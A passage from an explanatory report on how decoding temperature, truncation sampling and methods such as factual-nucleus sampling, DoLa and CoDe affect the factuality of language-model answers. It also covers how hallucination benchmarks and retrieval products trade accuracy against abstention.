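Complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point, and none of the changes was significant. Failures were slightly rarer at a temperature of zero for three models and slightly more common for the fourth. Temperature also had little effect on informativeness, which complete recall measures to some extent because it requires both versions of a fact. The usual settings for three of the four models already exclude unlikely tokens, so the results probably apply less to sampling without such limits.

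*HalluHard* (2026) found a similar result in longer conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and code, where temperature had a negligible effect on hallucination rates. Lowering the temperature is also sometimes impossible or inadvisable. The GPT models in that test did not allow a choice of temperature, and Google recommends keeping Gemini 3 at 1.0 because lower values may cause loops or worse performance. Some weaker models are more sensitive to temperature. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 1, but Falcon-7B's similarity to the reference answers fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset.

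### Loops at temperature zero

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that searching for the most probable text often produces bland writing or endless repetition. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, can't stop repeating a phrase once that phrase becomes the most probable continuation.

This still happens when models read long documents. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on document collections of 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, at four temperatures from 0 to 1. Software generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so every question had a known answer. Some questions were about things the documents never mention, and a specific answer to one of these counted as a fabrication.

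Given 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it hit the length limit in 14.1% of its answers at a temperature of zero, but in only 2.1% at a temperature of 1. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the rates were 2.6% and 0.05%. An endless loop gives the user no usable answer, so choosing a temperature of zero for factuality can make a model less informative. With 32,000 tokens, most models had almost no loops at any temperature.

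The results on accuracy are less clear. A temperature of zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. One of the three higher temperatures gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of the 90, and Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. The count doesn't support this, because it compares one temperature with the best of three. If temperature made no difference and every setting were equally noisy, one of the three higher temperatures would have the lowest fabrication rate in about 75% of combinations, compared with the 53% observed.

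The differences were also small, with a median gap in accuracy of about 2 percentage points between a model's best and worst temperature on the shortest documents. Results varied somewhat even at a temperature of zero, which should remove randomness. Qwen3 235B fabricated answers to 24.0% of the relevant questions on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type. The choice of model mattered far more, with overall accuracy ranging from 25% to 97%.

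### High temperatures and long outputs

Most systems run at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, often with truncated sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before the random choice. The main rules differ in what they keep:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps tokens with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.
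- Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest one.

With p set to 0.75, top-p keeps only 1921 and 1923 at a temperature of 1, because their probabilities add up to 0.80. At a temperature of 2 they add up to only 0.74, so top-p also keeps 1926. The effect can be much larger with a real vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of tokens. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a study of 29 open models. In one story by Llama-3.1-8B, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens that top-p kept at one step from 4 to 51,845. Top-nσ kept the same three tokens at both temperatures, because temperature divides all logits by the same number.

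La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested how thirteen small open models did on school mathematics problems and harder multiple-choice questions as the temperature rose above the usual range. Between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six more often ran out of space or never stated an answer, and much of their text was garbled, but they did not give wrong answers more often. Training after pretraining seems to affect the size of the loss, because Hermes-3-8B lost 19 points while Llama-3.1-8B, built on the same pretrained model, lost 38.

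Truncation helped only where accuracy had already fallen. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, it did not clearly improve the six stable models La Rosa tested with it. At 1.3, every truncation rule helped the fragile models, and the best rule for each model restored accuracy to within six points of its level at 0.7. Each test used only 50 questions, so small gains at the lower temperatures remain possible.

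Random token choices are more likely to ruin a longer answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a five-token answer fails 0.5% of the time and a thousand-token answer fails 63% of the time. Roush and colleagues explain failures in long outputs as an accumulation of small sampling errors, each of which makes it harder for the model to recover. Their results fit this explanation, though they did not measure the accumulation directly. At a temperature of 1, coding agents based on Qwen3.5-9B solved about a third of 100 software problems under every sampling rule. At a temperature of 2, they solved none with top-p and 51 with top-nσ.

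Another experiment showed that unlikely tokens cause much of the damage. When the software chose the set of allowed tokens at a temperature of 1 and applied the higher temperature only within that set, text sampled with min-p kept its quality up to a temperature of 3. In the usual order, with the higher temperature applied first, the quality collapsed. However, when the researchers forced models to write 16,000 tokens at a temperature of 1, quality fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5 under every truncation rule.

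These tests measured coding, writing and reading rather than factuality. In the test closest to factual recall, models had to find values hidden in novels of up to a million tokens. At a temperature of 1, the choice of truncation rule hardly mattered. At a temperature of 1.5 and the longest text length, models found 75% of the values with top-nσ, 59% with top-p and 48% without truncation.

### Why the studies disagree

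Much of the disagreement comes from the range of temperatures tested. In writing tests by Roush and colleagues, top-p sampling with p at 0.9 typically kept only two tokens per step at a temperature of 1. Models give most of the tokens they write a probability near 1, so lowering the temperature changes little. Large losses appear mainly at temperatures above 1, where unlikely tokens become much more probable.

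The effect of temperature also depends on the questions. If a test includes only questions that the model answers correctly at temperature zero, accuracy will fall as the temperature rises. A normal mix also includes questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and random sampling can sometimes correct these. Whether a short factual answer is right depends on only a few tokens, while in a long solution one bad token can spoil everything after it. In long document tasks, greedy decoding may get stuck repeating the same text.

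None of these studies measured how temperature changes the precision and level of detail of long factual answers by current models. A useful test would have several models write biographies at temperatures from 0 to 1, with and without truncation, and count supported, unsupported and irrelevant claims.

### Less randomness later in the sentence

An older study, *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022), did measure factuality in longer text and found a large effect. Lee, Ping and colleagues had pretrained models continue a given sentence and checked the results against Wikipedia. Under top-p, 33.3% of the names and other specific entities the largest model mentioned did not appear in the relevant article, compared with 20.9% under greedy decoding. These models had no later training in answering questions, and continuing a sentence leaves many more options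 open than answering a question does.

Greedy decoding was more factual partly at the expense of content. It can repeat a true sentence, which avoids adding false statements but gives the reader no new information. After a sentence about a symptom of lung cancer, for example, the largest model repeated the same estimate of new cases over and over.

Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise called factual-nucleus sampling. Their reasoning was that randomness does less harm at the start of a sentence than at the end. "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot be false yet, but the model completed it with "a Lutheran minister", which was. Their rule therefore lowers p as the sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence,

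pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here p is the starting value, λ is the decay factor and ω is the minimum. With p and λ at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the value is 0.90 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth. It stays at 0.30 from the twelfth token until a new sentence begins, when it returns to 0.90.

The table shows results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, given true opening sentences. Diversity measures how much the wording varies across ten continuations.

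| Decoding | Entities not in the article | Continuations supported by Wikipedia | Diversity | Continuations ending in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Top-p | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling came close to greedy decoding in factuality, with much less repetition. It also made fewer errors than ordinary top-p at the same level of diversity, so the improvement did not come only from reducing randomness overall. But the study did not test relevance or count how many supported claims each text contained.

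### Changing which answer the model favours

Temperature and truncation never change which token is the most probable. Two methods from 2023 use a model's internal activity to do that.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and software can compute token probabilities from an early layer as well as from the last. DoLa, by Chuang and colleagues, favours tokens whose probability grew between the two, on the theory that factual knowledge has more influence in later layers. Suppose the early layer gives the three birth years probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the last layer gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing the later values by the earlier ones gives 0.83, 1.5 and 1, so DoLa would choose the second year, 1923, even though no temperature could make it the most probable year. Favouring such tokens helps only if the growth in their probability reflects knowledge.

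*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) later compared decoding methods and found modest benefits at best. With Llama 2 7B, DoLa raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 32.5% to 33.5% compared with greedy decoding. On a version of the dataset whose passages contain a substituted answer, DoLa lowered accuracy from 26.3% to 21.4%, possibly because giving more weight to the model's own knowledge makes it more likely to ignore the passage.

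Inference-time intervention, a method by Kenneth Li and colleagues, changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They first trained probes to find parts of the model whose activity differs between true and false answers. The method then pushes the activity of those parts in the direction associated with truth. Stronger pushes made answers more truthful but less helpful. Developers can adjust the strength to balance the two, as they can with a confidence threshold, but the most truthful setting isn't necessarily best for users.

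The main test for both methods was TruthfulQA, where a method cannot score well on both truth and informativeness by digressing. Its answers are short, so they provide little evidence of how much detail a model would include in a biography.

### Balancing a source with the conversation

When a system gives a model a source, the model may contradict it or simply copy it. In one example from Yang and colleagues, someone says Stephen Curry is their favourite basketball player and asks whether the other speaker knew he has a brother. A reply that recites the brother's playoff record and latest trade is faithful to the source but hardly continues the conversation.

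Their method, Collaborative Decoding (CoDe), calculates two sets of probabilities for each token, one with the source and one with only the conversation. It combines them as

p ∝ p_source^α × p_conversation^(1 − α)

The weight α controls the influence of the source and changes from token to token:

α = δ × C_source / (C_conversation + δ × C_source)

C measures confidence, which is higher when the top token is more probable and the rest of the distribution is less spread out. The factor δ grows as the two distributions differ more, so the source gets more influence when it conflicts with what the model has learned. At the best setting found, δ is at least 3, which gives the source at least three quarters of the weight when both distributions are equally confident.

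Suppose the source says that Michael Jordan played 15 seasons, but the model tends to say 14. With the source, the model gives 15 a probability of 0.6 and 14 a probability of 0.4. Without it, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. If the two predictions are weighted equally, 15 gets only 38% and the model wrongly answers 14. If α, the weight on the prediction made with the source, is 0.8, 15 gets 51%. CoDe then adjusts the scores of the leading tokens, favouring those that are similar in meaning to the source or that the model links closely to it, and picks the highest-scoring token without random sampling.

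Yang and colleagues compared CoDe with ten other decoding methods. The table gives some of their results for Llama 2 7B on conversations that come with a source. Context-aware decoding, one of the ten, amplifies the source's effect on next-token probabilities.

| Method | Judged faithful to the source | Variety of wording | Fit with the conversation | Use of the source without copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
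| Greedy | 86.9% | 31.4 | 57.3 | 30.0 |
| Top-p | 79.7% | 35.6 | 57.2 | 34.3 |
| Factual-nucleus | 82.0% | 34.1 | 57.3 | 32.9 |
| DoLa | 87.3% | 32.8 | 56.2 | 32.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 90.4% | 29.2 | 52.8 | 21.7 |
| CoDe | 90.8% | 35.6 | 57.6 | 29.9 |

CoDe was the most faithful method and had the same variety of wording as top-p. But it scored lower than top-p for using the source without copying, so it did not improve every aspect of what the paper calls expressiveness. Five people compared replies to 200 prompts and found CoDe's more faithful than those of the other methods they judged. For naturalness, they preferred CoDe's replies 1.5 times as often as greedy decoding's.

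The score for fit with the conversation is the closest measure of relevance, but it only measures how similar the reply and the conversation are in meaning. No score counts supported claims, so little can be learned from the results about how detailed the replies are. Faithfulness also differs from factuality, because a reply that is faithful to a mistaken source repeats its mistake.

The gains were smaller for stronger models. With Qwen2.5-14B, CoDe raised the share of replies judged faithful from 91.9% under greedy decoding to 92.6%, but did not change how well the replies fit the conversation.

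## Whether more knowledgeable models escape the trade-off

The trade-off between guessing and abstaining arises only when a model lacks a fact, so it might fade as models learn more. Results from the past year partly support this. The leading models make fewer errors on hard factual questions than they did in 2025, and much of the improvement comes from broader knowledge. But broader knowledge hasn't reliably made models better at abstaining when they lack the answer.

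### Two ways to count errors

The company Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience*, a test of what models can recall without a search tool. The first version had 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics, including taxation, public policy and Python libraries. Besides accuracy, it reports two figures:

- Index = percentage correct − percentage incorrect
- Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + abstained)

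Suppose a model has an accuracy of 61.6% and a hallucination rate of 49.8%. It failed to answer 38.4% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 49.8% of those, or about 19.1% of all questions. The index is 61.6 − 19.1, or about 42. The remaining 19% or so of questions are abstentions and partially correct answers.

The index is 100 times the score described in the discussion of scoring rules, with a 1-point penalty. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that abstains on everything has a rate of 0%. The rate can also rise while errors fall. A model with 40% correct and 30% wrong has a rate of 50%, while one with 80% correct and 15% wrong makes half as many errors but has a rate of 75%.

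### More knowledge, with and without more caution

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8, the highest score), GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the three most accurate models, but they guessed so often that they scored below zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but it answered only 17% of the questions correctly and got about 22% wrong.

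The table shows some of the models that Artificial Analysis has tested since then. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the other figures. Claude Fable 5.2 was tested on a later version of the test, so its results are not directly comparable with the others.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 41.4% | 37.6% | 64.2% | 4 |
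| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 55.9% | 40.1% | 90.9% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55.3% | 22.3% | 49.9% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly than Grok 4 but also gave slightly more wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but gave wrong answers 18 percentage points less often, so almost all of its gain on the index came from declining to answer more of the questions it would have got wrong. It seems to be better at selecting which questions to answer, though it may also have learned some facts and withheld about as many others.

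Claude Fable 5 instead had a share of correct answers ten points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, with about the same share of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate was still higher, because those errors made up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 in September, correct and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, which left the index unchanged. With any penalty above 1 for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 would have scored lower than Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a similar pattern in Opus 5, which scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points.

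A model's size has a clearer effect on its knowledge than on its caution. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted a strong relationship between accuracy and size among models with published weights. But caution can vary widely between small models with similar accuracy. In the March 2026 results of *AA-Omniscience*, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B each answered about 8% of the questions correctly. Gemma got 91% wrong, while Llama got 38% wrong and mostly abstained on the rest.

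In the same results, reasoning had mixed effects. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high increased correct answers by about 3 points and wrong ones by 1 point. For Claude Opus 4.6, going from no reasoning to the maximum setting increased correct answers by only about 1 point but reduced wrong ones by 9 points.

### The current leaders

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in the current results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. In September, the highest index on the old version was 44, for GPT-6 Astra. Because the questions changed, it is impossible to say how much of the difference is progress, but a harder test is unlikely to have raised the top score.

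Memorised test questions are also unlikely to explain high scores. Some of the questions are public, but across 86 models in October, the average scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

Fable 5.2 still gets about 12% of all questions wrong, more than the roughly 9% on which it abstains or gives a partial answer.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, both have a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model. Fable 5.2 takes the top three places on the index at different reasoning settings, the third with a score of 64, so neither Gemini version scored higher. At a hallucination rate of 4%, a score of 64 requires an accuracy of about 65%. The Gemini versions therefore answered at most that share of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2, but they got no more than 4% wrong.

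Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose one of the Gemini versions answered 60% of the questions correctly, and therefore 1.6% wrongly. With a penalty of 1, it would score 58 and Fable 5.2 would score 67. With a penalty of 3, it would score 55 and Fable 5.2 would score 43.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without much knowledge or judgement. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. MiniCPM5-1B, which is even smaller, had a rate of 1% on the old version of the test.

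Combining the rate with accuracy can also penalize a model for answering more questions correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall ranking of models gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on 9. If it answers one of those 9 correctly instead, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 57% to 60%, because the 12 errors are now divided by 20 instead of 21. The model gains 0.10 points for accuracy and loses 0.14 for the hallucination rate, so its overall score falls even though it has become more informative without making any new errors.

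### What retrieval changes

A model can state a fact it didn't learn in training if the fact is in its prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. In August 2026, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires tested three commercial products that work this way (*Why RAGs Hallucinate*, 2026). The products came from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, which employs all three researchers. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4, the model behind the OpenAI product, without any documents.

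Each system answered 1,000 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA three times. The products searched a collection with one web document for each question. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −4, so a system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. The prompts didn't mention the penalty for errors.

For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. In these cases, a product that is supposed to answer from its documents should decline, and do Rosario and colleagues kept the questions to see whether the products would. The products' score counts any answer to these questions as an error, even if it is true. The table's columns for correct and wrong answers are based only on whether an answer is true.

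| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score | Answered when the document lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 55.4% | 16.0% | −1.93 | – |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 0.86 | 22.2% |
| Google | 96.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.79 | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 2.3% | 11.1% | 0.77 | 16.7% |

Retrieval improved both factuality and informativeness. When it could retrieve documents, GPT-5.4 gave more than three times as many correct answers and almost no wrong ones. But the conditions were very favourable, because the collection contained the answers to 982 of the 1,000 questions. An ordinary collection of company documents would have many more gaps.

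When the three products answered, 97% to 98% of their answers were correct. They differed much more in what they did when the document lacked the answer. Google's product answered in 53 of 54 such trials, getting 33 right from the model's memory and 20 wrong. Even with credit for the right answers, it would have averaged −0.87 points per trial, compared with zero for always declining. The other two products would also have scored slightly better on these questions by always declining.

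The hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience shows how separate the two kinds of improvement are. Of the questions GPT-5.4 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, to 78% without documents and 37% with them. Google's product had a rate of 94%, although only 3% of all its answers were wrong, because retrieval left it with few questions it couldn't answer and it guessed on nearly all of those.

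According to do Rosario and colleagues, the difference comes mainly from how each product behaves when a search finds little. On questions whose documents contained the answer, CustomGPT.ai's product abstained 289 times, and in 258 of these cases it had cited no sources. Google's product had passages attached to practically every request and almost always answered. Declining when a search finds nothing would not prevent most of the remaining errors, because at least 98% of the wrong answers from both products on these questions came with retrieved passages. The passages may not have been enough to answer the question, or the model may have misread them.

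The penalty also affects the ranking, but less than it did for the models without documents. OpenAI's product came first at every penalty from 1 to 9. Google's was second at a penalty of 1 and last of the three at a penalty of 9.

The researchers' employer sells one of the three products, but that product came last on the main score, and the researchers published the records needed to check the results. The test of missing answers is too small to rank OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's products, which are one question apart on it. Each product also used a different language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate their search systems. All the models used little or no reasoning. CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often, although only OpenAI's and Google's were instructed to decline when the documents had no answer.

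A model's memory of public facts is often right, which makes guessing about them less harmful. Although they didn't test it, do Rosario and colleagues suspect that a product with the same habit would invent answers about contracts or medical records that the model has never seen. Roig came closer to testing this by using documents about invented facts, and the models did fabricate answers.

### What short questions leave out

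A short factual question has a one-fact answer, so the question largely determines how much detail is needed, and a correct answer is relevant almost by definition. AA-Omniscience and the retrieval study therefore measure factuality and whether a model answers at all, but they can't show how a model uses greater knowledge in a long answer.

Suppose a model can write a biography with 40 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, so it makes two errors on average. If it learns more, it could raise the chance to 98% for the same 40 claims and average fewer than one error. It could also leave those claims unchanged and add 20 that it has only partly learned, each with a 50% chance of being true, which would raise the average to 12 errors. Accuracy on a test of short questions could rise in both cases. The longer biography would contain more correct information but also many more errors. The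 model could also use its extra knowledge to add filler claims.

Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, that is closer to this kind of work. Models read case documents and write memos, summaries and other legal texts for 120 tasks. Each task has 44 to 90 criteria for what the text must contain. For the main score, a text must meet all of them, and a single serious false statement about the case reduces the task's score to zero. To find such statements, one language model lists possible errors and another tries to dismiss them. Artificial Analysis added this check after Harvey, the legal software firm behind the tasks, found that when legal experts compared two otherwise thorough texts, false statements strongly influenced which one they preferred.

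This rule makes it hard to score well with a short text, which will probably miss some criteria, or with one that says more than the documents support. But the test measures how well a model uses documents rather than what it remembers, and the check for false statements doesn't cover citations of statutes or earlier cases. There is also no general penalty for irrelevant material, so a memo twice as long as the lawyer needs can still get full marks unless one of the criteria rules out the extra material.
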